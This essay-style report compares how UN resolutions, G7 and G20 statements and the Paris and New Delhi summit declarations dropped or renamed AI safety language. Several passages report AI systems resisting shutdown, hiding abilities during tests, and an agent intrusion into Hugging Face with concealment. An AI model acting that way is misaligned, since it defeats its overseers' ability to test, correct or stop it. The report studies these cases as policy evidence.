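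These texts exclude military uses of AI, although the easiest catastrophes to imagine involve weapons. Resolution 79/325 confines the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that it therefore could not examine the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that touches on military matters, though it could still consider such use by terrorists. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

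The Assembly does discuss military AI, but in a different committee and with different diplomats. In late 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons, over the objections of nuclear-armed states. The Assembly's texts on "safe" AI do not discuss AI and mass death.

### Is lack of access a safety problem?

The UN General Assembly seems at first to confuse a lack of access to AI with a lack of safety. A country without hospitals has a serious problem, but few people would call that a hospital safety problem.

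The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains a better argument than the resolutions do. By the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. Citing the UN's trade and development agency, the panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Most governments therefore depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

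AI that works poorly in a language can harm its speakers in ordinary ways. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and safeguards that developers tested in English may miss a scam built around East African mobile payments.

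These are failures of product safety, and they harm people who had no say in the product. The argument is weaker for the other half of the Assembly's complaint, that poor countries will miss out on growth. Missing out is a real loss, but calling it a risk of AI lets a government claim to be working on AI safety by buying more AI. The resolutions mix product failures with missed growth, so a reader has to separate them clause by clause.

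### What the panel wrote about losing control

The panel has forty members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026, with the United States and one other country objecting. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, lead the panel. Bengio also chairs the international report that began at Bletchley.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its summary uses the word "catastrophic", which governments had kept out of the UN resolutions. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use AI for attacks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, or people might lose control of highly autonomous systems because reliable methods for controlling them are lacking.

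The evidence for the second route came mostly from laboratories, where models had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel was more concerned about testing. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that can also deceive could hide a dangerous ability during an ordinary safety evaluation. The report also notes that "human oversight", a phrase the resolutions use often, has no measurable meaning yet. Nobody has established when a person must intervene, or what that person must be able to reverse.

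The panel uses "alignment" broadly. Its list of prominent alignment risks includes bias, sycophancy (flattering users and confirming whatever they already believe), deception, and loss of control of powerful AI. The panel links sycophancy to several deaths. Because the term is so broad, two governments can both promise to work on alignment while one is thinking of chatbots for lonely teenagers and the other of AI agents that escape human control.

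The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI became more specific in September, when it released its first short brief as world leaders arrived in New York. The brief was about an episode that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in this case, outside a laboratory.

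The panel was cautious about drawing conclusions from one incident. It found that basic cybersecurity had been poor, which is fixable. More seriously, it found that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

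The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". In UN usage, this term means that a threat to one state concerns all of them. The Security Council, which is responsible for dealing with such threats, returned to AI that same month.

No government has to accept the July report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any state. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

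### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel's report appeared. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss AI governance with the aim of advancing the development goals and closing digital divides. Delegations came from 163 countries, almost six times as many as endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

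How the organizers grouped the topics shows where they thought control belonged. In the United Nations program, the session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also covered making different countries' rules compatible. "Robust human oversight" was in another session, with human rights and transparency. Neither session was designed to address how to stop a runaway agent, though a delegate could have raised the question in either.

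Speakers meant different things by safety. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children, whom he wanted to protect from manipulation and abuse, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue, wanted "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress on building capacity in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

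According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners wanted firmer limits and asked the chairs to include "red lines" in their summary. Their list covered biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. They relied on the 2024 American resolution, which shows how broadly it can be read. Some of their demands concerned military uses, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

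The meeting's two chairs wrote a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and the second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. Loss of control is not among them, even though the panel had presented its report at the same meeting. The subject may well have come up at the meeting, but the chairs evidently did not hear most governments agreeing about it.

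### The G20's list

G20 leaders have reused one sentence about AI since 2023. In New Delhi that September, they promised to protect "people's rights and safety" and listed what countries must address: human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias, privacy and data protection. The Bletchley Declaration, issued less than two months later, has nearly the same list in the same order, but follows it with the dangers of frontier AI, where the G20 text continues with a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and the Sustainable Development Goals.

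In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the G20 leaders kept the list, put the UN's "safe, secure and trustworthy" in front of it, and added concerns about workers and digital divides. They did not borrow from the Bletchley declaration, although it seems to have borrowed from their earlier text. By then, the EU and fifteen of the G20's nineteen member countries had endorsed the Bletchley declaration; the exceptions were Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

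South Africa, which hosted the G20 in 2025, placed AI under sustainable development and used its presidency to promote an "AI for Africa" initiative. The leaders who met in Johannesburg that November adopted no sentence on catastrophic harm, even though the United States boycotted the summit and had no delegate there to object to one.

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025. It cut back the usual program of meetings and announced three themes: less regulation, affordable energy, and new technology. Its leaders' summit is due near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, so as of early December there is no leaders' declaration from the US presidency to compare with the others.

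### One Chinese word for safety and security

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before it endorsed Britain's Bletchley Declaration. It wanted a UN institution for AI, a testing system based on levels of risk, open-source technology and a share of the benefits for every country, as Wasil and Durgin record. The initiative also calls for AI to always remain under human control, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold other countries back.

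All these texts use the word *anquan*, which translators have to render as either "safety" or "security". One Chinese standards committee has issued both "security requirements" for generative AI and an "AI safety governance framework", and both Chinese titles contain *anquan*.

The Chinese word *anquan* can cover misalignment, censorship and state security, which an English reader sees as three separate subjects. The security requirements address all three. In the passages that Wasil and Durgin translate, the committee warns about deceptive and self-copying models, and it also treats as a risk any output that violates "core Socialist values" or incites the overthrow of the socialist system. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day.

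The same ambiguity appears in news reports. When Guterres asked for the safety of children in Geneva, Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech used *anquan*. Later in the article, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, regretted that developing countries lack the means to carry out *anquan* audits of AI. An *anquan* audit could mean checking whether a model harms its users or whether a foreign power can get into it.

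When Chinese diplomats accept the English phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", readers cannot tell from the text whether the diplomats cared more about safety or security. This ambiguity does not make Chinese statements insincere.

In July 2025 China followed the initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its passage on *anquan* proposes risk assessments, sharing information about threats, emergency responses and research to make models easier to interpret. Most of the plan is about infrastructure, industry, open source and help for developing countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) connect safety with development in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. They argue that export controls and "technological blockades" limit cooperation and so weaken the world's response to AI risks. On this view American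 chip policy is a safety problem. The argument serves China's interests, but countries do seldom share test results with a rival that is trying to slow them down.

The BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted their own statement on AI governance in Rio in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the center of that governance, respect for each country's laws and sovereignty, and access and capacity-building for the global South. They also said governance should address risk, but they were more concerned with who would do the governing.

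### Does consensus keep catastrophe out?

The need for agreement among nearly 200 governments is a plausible but perhaps inadequate explanation for the wording of the UN texts. On this explanation, at least one government will object to a word like "catastrophic", and the word will be removed.

Speakers at the Security Council's first formal debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, openly discussed catastrophic risks. Guterres told the Council that the technology's own creators had warned of "catastrophic and existential" risks. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a runaway horse and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who later co-wrote the World Internet Conference report, spoke about the risk of human extinction. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and preferred to leave the discussion to experts,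 possibly for years.

So Russia might have objected to a strong text. But comparing the Assembly's resolution with speeches in the Council is unfair to the Assembly, because a speech needs nobody's consent and the Council adopted no text that day. The Council also has a different job, which is to deal with threats to peace. The United States had introduced its resolution under an Assembly agenda item on economic and social conferences, where delegates expect to discuss development.

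The number of governments behind a declaration is a poor predictor of whether it uses the word "catastrophic". Twenty-eight countries accepted the word at Bletchley, but the G20, with twenty-one members, left it out in New Delhi and again in Rio, and the seven G7 leaders left it out in Apulia. The UN panel wrote about loss of control even though its members come from countries as different as China, Russia, Iran and the United States. They were scientists with no instructions from their governments, which suggests that such instructions matter more than the variety of nationalities.

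Fifty-five countries sponsored the UN General Assembly draft of 11 March 2024, including every member of the G7, all of which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The sponsors had presumably softened the draft in private talks before they published it, so it doesn't show what they first wanted. But no published draft of any of the four texts contains a sentence on catastrophic harm that an opponent then removed, so there is no proof that countries cut anything to reach consensus.

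The sponsors also chose to seek consensus. They could have settled for a majority, as the sponsors of the text on nuclear command did. But a text adopted without a vote carries more authority, so sponsors have a reason not to propose anything that might provoke a vote. The claim is probably right in this weaker form.

I put more weight on what the sponsors needed to offer. Developing countries hold most of the seats in the Assembly. Few of them can build a frontier model, and many have citizens whom today's models misinterpret. A sponsor seeking 120 partners will attract more of them by offering computing power and training than by warning about frontier models they do not have.

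## When did these concerns drop out of the texts?

Misalignment and severe harm disappeared from the AI summits' declarations before the word "safety" did. In May 2024 the ministers in Seoul still wrote about models that deceive their supervisors. Nine months later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, governments mentioned no such danger, though they used "safety" four times. The G7 leaders who met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 did not use the word in their statement on AI, and neither did the governments that met in New Delhi in February 2026.

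The five questions from the first section get thin answers from all three texts.

| Question | Paris, February 2025 | Kananaskis, June 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Inequality between countries, concentrated markets, energy use, damage to "information integrity" | Strain on power grids, disruption of jobs, exclusion of poorer countries | None directly; AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources comes closest |
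| How severe? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| By what route? | Not stated | Growing use of AI, or lack of access to it | Not stated |
| From which systems? | AI in general | AI in general | AI in general |
| Who must act? | Governments and their partners, through new platforms and observatories | G7 governments and their ministers | Industry, through "voluntary measures", and whoever joins the voluntary schemes |

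None of the three mentions frontier AI, weapons or people losing control of a system.

### Paris

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. The summit first listed 58 countries, including China and India, as endorsers, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The environmental organization Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The United States and Britain did not endorse the statement, for different reasons.

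"Safe" appears twice in the statement, both times in a list of adjectives such as "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Governments also wanted "a global reflection" on AI that would cover safety, innovation, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and several other subjects.

Only one paragraph, near the end, still addresses the earlier concerns. In it, the governments first state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which they call "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

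A commentary republished by eTrade for all, which welcomed the change of direction, placed the verb "note" "just short of ignoring". This is a fair reading of how the governments treated the companies' commitments, but it leaves out that they used "commend", which is warm by diplomatic standards, for the meetings where those commitments were made. The commentary also took the title "statement", instead of "declaration", as a sign of lower ambition. That is weak evidence, since the Seoul ministers also called their far more detailed text a statement.

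The Paris text's promise to "keep addressing" risks to information integrity is more revealing than either verb, because it implies that governments had been working on this all along. A reader who knew only that text might conclude that Bletchley had been about misinformation. Many internet companies call the department that removes scams and abusive posts "trust and safety". The drafters may not have meant the phrase so specifically, but the only risk they went on to name is one that such a department would handle.

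The Seoul ministers had wanted proposals on risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement neither reports any nor explains why there were none. It names about a dozen international initiatives, but not the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition had come out the month before.

### Kananaskis

Most of the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement, "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), is about getting people to use AI. The leaders launched a "Grand Challenge" to bring AI into government offices and a roadmap to help small firms adopt it. They also told their ministers to write a work plan on AI and energy, and promised developing countries better access to the technology.

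The word "safe" appears once, in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI at work. "Risks" also appears once, where the leaders acknowledge that developing countries fear "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution".

Otherwise the leaders wrote about "negative externalities", an economist's term for harms that fall on outsiders, such as a family whose electricity bill rises when a data center opens nearby. The term would also cover an engineered plague, but two of its four appearances are about energy, and the leaders did not explain the other two.

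At Apulia in 2024, the G7 leaders promised to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". At Kananaskis in 2025, they changed this to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", which should also promote "our national security". The G7 is a continuing body that reuses its own agreed language, so this is better evidence of a deliberate change than any omission from the Paris text. All seven governments had accepted "safe" a year earlier, so someone must have at least preferred a different word. The G7 technology ministers repeated the new phrase in Montreal that December (G7, 2025).

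*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an essay for the American website Lawfare, describes the G7's tone as coming full circle, from early enthusiasm through worry and back again. In 2025 the leaders went further than that, mentioning neither safety nor misuse, although they had mentioned both at Charlevoix in 2018.

### New Delhi

More governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration than any earlier summit text. The AI Impact Summit (2026) published it with a list of 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total rose from 88 to 91 within three days. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) give 92 countries in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The United States, China,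 Britain and Russia endorsed the declaration.

Anda Bologa of CEPA wrote that the declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". The official text confirms this:

| Word | Times used |
|---|---|
| "Risk" | 0 |
| "Safety" or "safe" | 0 |
| "Security" | 2 |
| "Trust" | 1, plus four uses of "trusted", "trustworthy" and "trustworthiness" |
| "Voluntary" | 10 |

Bologa's quotation about security slightly overstates the commitment. In CEPA's version, "potential security aspects remain important", but in the official sentence, "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which commits governments to even less.

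Singh and colleagues also counted references to AI safety, finding 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. The trend is right, but the Paris count includes two uses of "safe", and one of the other four references is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention human rights, privacy, bias or discrimination, all of which governments had covered at Bletchley. The words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in it either, although a press summary, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions.

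The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*. Under each one, governments "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary initiative.

| Pillar | What the governments favor | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to build and use AI | A charter on spreading AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, and copying uses that work | The Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing them |
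| Secure and trusted AI | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Research facilities for more countries | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI that gives people knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Skills, training and AI literacy | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
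| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The passage on "resilience", where an engineer might look for safety, is mainly about energy and cost. The pillar on secure and trusted AI comes closest to safety. In it, the governments recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They do not say what the systems should be secure against.

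Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, made separate promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that they have "flexibility" in how they do this testing.

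Nolan's article calls the New Delhi commitments "safety commitments". The promise about languages arguably fits that description, because a medical chatbot that mistranslates a drug could hurt a patient. But none of the commitments would stop a company from releasing a model, whereas in Seoul sixteen companies had agreed not to deploy one if they could not keep its risks within limits.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of it had reached the official outcome. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister of India, the host country, did raise safety in his opening speech, which no other government had to endorse. Global Government Forum quotes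 him calling for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and reports that he also called for putting human safety at the heart of AI.

### Counting the G7's promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the commitments leaders make at each summit. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), by the group's director, reports 24 commitments on AI at Charlevoix in 2018, of which 21 dealt with risks. Leaders made only two in the next four years, then six at Hiroshima in 2023 and 25 at Apulia in 2024. Their AI statement at Kananaskis in 2025 contained 47, more than at any earlier summit, but only eight recognized any risk, compared with the 21 at Charlevoix.

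The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a distinct and reasonably precise promise about the future that leaders make together and that binds them politically. "We will" and "we intend to" normally qualify, while "we welcome" and "we note" do not. Coders also split sentences, so a pledge to import less energy through conservation and through alternative fuels counts as two commitments because it names two methods. Splitting turned the twelve numbered commitments of the Charlevoix text into 23 in Kirton's list, although the same article gives the total as 24.

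These rules make the count a poor guide to how worried governments were. The Kananaskis sentence "We will power AI now and into the future" scores one, while the Bletchley sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" would score zero because it describes a danger but contains no promise.

Coders also give a promise to publish a toolkit the same weight as a promise to ban something. Kirton added a rough test of ambition to the manual in March 2026, but it is based on the verbs used. "Promote" counts as ambitious, so a promise to promote AI adoption would score well even if it had little effect.

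The count omits the most important G7 text on AI, the Hiroshima code of conduct. The six commitments counted for 2023 come from the leaders' summit in May, and the code followed in October. A chart of these figures would therefore show 2023 as a quiet year. Scott acknowledges in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* that the year's word total would have been higher if it had included the Hiroshima Process.

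Coders also applied "risk" more broadly to the Charlevoix commitments than to the Kananaskis ones, so the fall from 88% to 17% exaggerates the change. To count 21 of the Charlevoix commitments as dealing with risks, they must have included some with no obvious connection to danger, such as involving marginalized people in developing AI or encouraging small firms to use it. For Kananaskis, they did not count a promise to encourage girls to study science and engineering. None of the eight risk commitments at Kananaskis is about catastrophic harm or loss of control, and two of them are nearly identical.

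AI took up about a third of the commitments made at the Kananaskis summit. Kirton puts the 47 AI commitments at 36% of the total, but the table in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit* (Kirton, 2025) shows that this total leaves out the 18 commitments in the chair's summary. Including them lowers the share to about 32%. *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) gives 47% because it counts the whole digital economy, including quantum computing.

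Kirton adds that G7 members have kept 92% of their promises on AI, an average based on four assessed commitments to reskill workers, share research, rally partners and set up the Hiroshima Process. The average does not show whether governments would keep a promise on dangerous models.

### Omitted, renamed or moved?

It is more useful to ask whether governments omitted each concern, renamed it or left it to a companion document than to treat all these changes as one event in which safety vanished, as commentators tend to do.

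Loss of control is the clearest omission. None of the three texts has a phrase that covers systems people can't correct or shut down. None covers misalignment either, unless "trustworthy" is stretched to include it. This doesn't prove that anyone removed the subject from the Paris and New Delhi texts, because each host started afresh. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China had both endorsed, also remained on the record.

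Renaming is easiest to see in New Delhi. Singh and colleagues report that the working group behind the third pillar was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", where countries could share ways of testing AI. The declaration uses the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and governments recognize a "Trusted AI Commons" that seems to be the same project. A search for "safety" would miss this commons, although the work on testing apparently continued.

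A new name can still change what officials work on. A ministry could reasonably spend a security budget on stopping terrorists from using a model to design a virus, but it would have more trouble justifying research on a model that deceives its own developers when nobody has attacked anything. The word "secure" therefore covers much of the concern about misuse but little of the concern about misalignment. The British and American safety institutes, which both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, partly fit this pattern. According to Singh and colleagues, they test for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

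The G7 left its gravest concerns in a companion document. In the annex to the Kananaskis statement, the leaders promised to "raise awareness" of the framework companies use to report on the Hiroshima code of conduct, so the code remained G7 policy, as it had at Apulia. But the leaders now valued it mainly as a way to win customers' trust, and they wanted to turn its principles into tools that would unlock "market opportunities".

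Paris also had a companion text. A working group of 29 states, with companies, international organizations and campaigners, spent seven months surveying the governance of AI. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the group, includes safety frameworks in the survey. It gives safety concerns much weaker support than the G7 code does, because the two chairs issued it themselves. A diplomat who wants to restore a concern can quote the code as agreed language, but can cite the chairs' statement only as the opinion of two officials.

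### Retreat or correction?

Kraus thinks the change was a dangerous gamble. AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments have no reliable way to verify that a rival is keeping its promises. Rules among countries with different interests can take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a disaster will have to improvise. Kraus concedes that waiting has advantages, since rules written early may not fit later systems. A law requiring one test before release, for example, would make little sense for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

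Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet are angrier, mostly about the Paris summit, in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI. They describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They complain that the organizers sidelined the scientists who had written the safety report and left no room in the program for companies to account for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

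The commentary on eTrade for all describes the same shift as a success. In its account, the Bletchley summit had focused governments on speculative long-term risks, and the Paris summit returned their attention to jobs, consumer protection and the power of a few large companies. Singh and colleagues make a milder case, describing a discussion that "gradually matured" from existential threats to making AI reliable and useful. They argue that, for most of the world, access to AI is a proper subject for a summit even before safety is settled.

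The correction argument is persuasive for Paris. Governments there wrote about concentrated markets, working conditions and AI's energy use, which the Bletchley Declaration covered little or not at all. The word "speculative" was also fairer in February 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

The idea that governments were turning from distant harms to present ones works much less well for New Delhi, because the declaration leaves out bias, privacy and discrimination as well as extinction. Singh and colleagues think India broadened the earlier focus on safety by bringing in security, but the declaration drops safety as it adds security, so its focus is not broader. They also take the large number of endorsements as a sign of success. Bologa argues more convincingly that almost any government could accept the declaration because it contains no definite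 requirements on testing, disclosure or liability.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, give another reason to doubt that the summits corrected anything. They do not champion the Bletchley agenda, and they argue that solidarity and AI's effects on society were not central to any of the summits. They report that the organizers in New Delhi gave technology executives the main stage and put the only all-women panel in a distant room, as the last session of the last day. On this view, commerce displaced safety, and the people AI already harms gained nothing from the change.

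The retreat argument also has a weakness, since governments can keep working on a subject that a declaration omits. Kraus lists a good deal of work that continued through 2025, including joint testing by the safety institutes, new technical standards and plans for the UN's scientific panel. The loss was narrower but still serious. Governments stopped repeating language they had only just agreed on, and they let the one task with a deadline, the work on thresholds, lapse without comment.

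The G7 leaders at Kananaskis could have addressed safety without giving up growth. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) lists measures they could have agreed on without becoming less competitive, such as joint research on testing models and shared intelligence about attacks that use AI. The leaders' statement is about 1,800 words long, so it had room for a paragraph on either.

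## What do drafts and recycled phrases show about how the wording was settled?

Governments rarely publish drafts of their declarations, but at least parts of the drafts of the Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi texts became public. In each, the wording on safety already matched the final version, so any disagreement about it had been settled before outsiders saw a draft.

### New Delhi, nine days early

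The New Delhi declaration allows the fullest comparison between a draft and a final text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels sent to EU governments on 10 February 2026, nine days before the participants gathered. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text.

| Part of the text | Differences between the draft and the final text |
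|---|---|
| Preamble | Corrections to two grammatical slips, "centred" for "centered", and no more "(number)" before "countries" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | None |
| Science | One extra comma |
| The other five pillars and the conclusion | None |
| Endorsers | Real names in place of "A", "B" and "C", under a heading that now includes international organizations |

None of these changes affects the wording on risk, security, trust or voluntariness. The draft already contained the phrase "potential security aspects" and all ten uses of "voluntary", and lacked the words "safe" and "risk".

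The EU's procedures help explain why the wording was settled so early. The European Commission was to endorse the declaration for the whole EU, but first needed the member governments' approval. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January, so the EU had less than four weeks to influence the wording. By 12 February officials had prepared the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a proposal that governments approve the text in writing. The next day the Council circulated the same wording again, including its grammatical errors. Adding a sentence on loss of control after that would probably have required another legal review by all 27 governments.

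The declaration was therefore finished before the summit began, so the people who lobbied ministers in the corridors about loss of control were too late to change it.

India published the summit declaration a day late to gather more signatories, according to its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He said in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) that more than 70 had signed and India hoped to pass 80. The evidence supports his explanation rather than a last-minute dispute over wording. An early copy, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), lists 87 countries. The ministry's later copy has the same wording but lists 90, adding Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The ministry's list has 92 entries including the EU and the UN's agricultural fund, which is probably how Singh and colleagues arrived at 92 countries.

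### Before the draft

At least two substantial changes came earlier. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It also notes that the final text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of the Indian prime minister's address. The draft of 10 February already uses the new name and omits "inclusivity", so negotiators had settled both points by then.

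The headings fit this account. Singh and colleagues list a working group on inclusion, but the declaration's matching heading is "Access for Social Empowerment".

The work on the commons seems to have changed less than the commons' name. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, still describes the Trusted AI Commons as a repository of "technical AI safety resources", including benchmarks and tools for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If a government did object, it apparently objected more to the word "safety" than to the work itself.

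The draft may also contain two traces of earlier editing. The phrase "we will work to fostering shared understanding" could be the result of an editor replacing "we are committed to" without changing "fostering", in which case the earlier wording made a commitment where the draft promises only an effort. In the passage on security, governments recognize "industry-led voluntary measures, and the adoption of technical solutions, and appropriate policy frameworks". The second "and" looks like the start of an addition to a finished list, perhaps for a government that did not want to leave security to companies. India's editors corrected "fostering" but left the extra "and". This evidence is thin, since careless typing would explain both slips.

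### Paris and Kananaskis

In the week before the Paris summit of February 2025, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published a complete draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. Its safety paragraph is word for word the one that governments endorsed. The draft already lacked the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised in Seoul.

The leak gave critics time to object, but the paragraph on safety did not change. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British safety institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing "except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, called it a wasted opportunity. By the first morning of the summit, the leak was "the talk of the town", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Bradley also thought that signing would not be in the new American administration's interests and that Britain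 should consider declining too, and neither country signed.

The Paris draft makes it more likely that the host left out catastrophic harm from the start, and that no other government had to remove it. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", so she would have had little reason to include them in a draft.

One sentence on governance did vary between copies of the AI Action Summit statement. In the leaked draft and the final text, governments only take note of discussions in other international forums. In the copy that the EU Council circulated on 7 February, they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This presumably refers to the survey by the Indian and French officials' working group, so the group gets less credit in the final text. France may have added the sentence after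 30 January and then removed it, or the Council may have put a new cover on an older text. The second explanation is more likely because the Council's cover note mentions only "a minor update in the title".

The Council's copy also has a footnote that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The footnote is missing from Transformer's copy, but it may have been lost when someone pasted the document into a web page.

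The only public evidence of how the Kananaskis wording was settled is one sentence from a draft. Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst quoted it in *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion*, published by POLITICO the day before the leaders issued their statement in June 2025. The sentence calls for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and matches the final version except for one comma. "Safe" had therefore been dropped before the statement came out, but a draft quoted only a day earlier cannot show whether that happened that week or months before.

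### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from

The three adjectives were in use separately, and in no fixed order, before they became a slogan. In May 2023 the G7 leaders called for technical standards for "trustworthy" AI, according to Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023). The American *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) includes a strategy on "safety and security" that aims to design systems that are "trustworthy, reliable, dependable, and safe".

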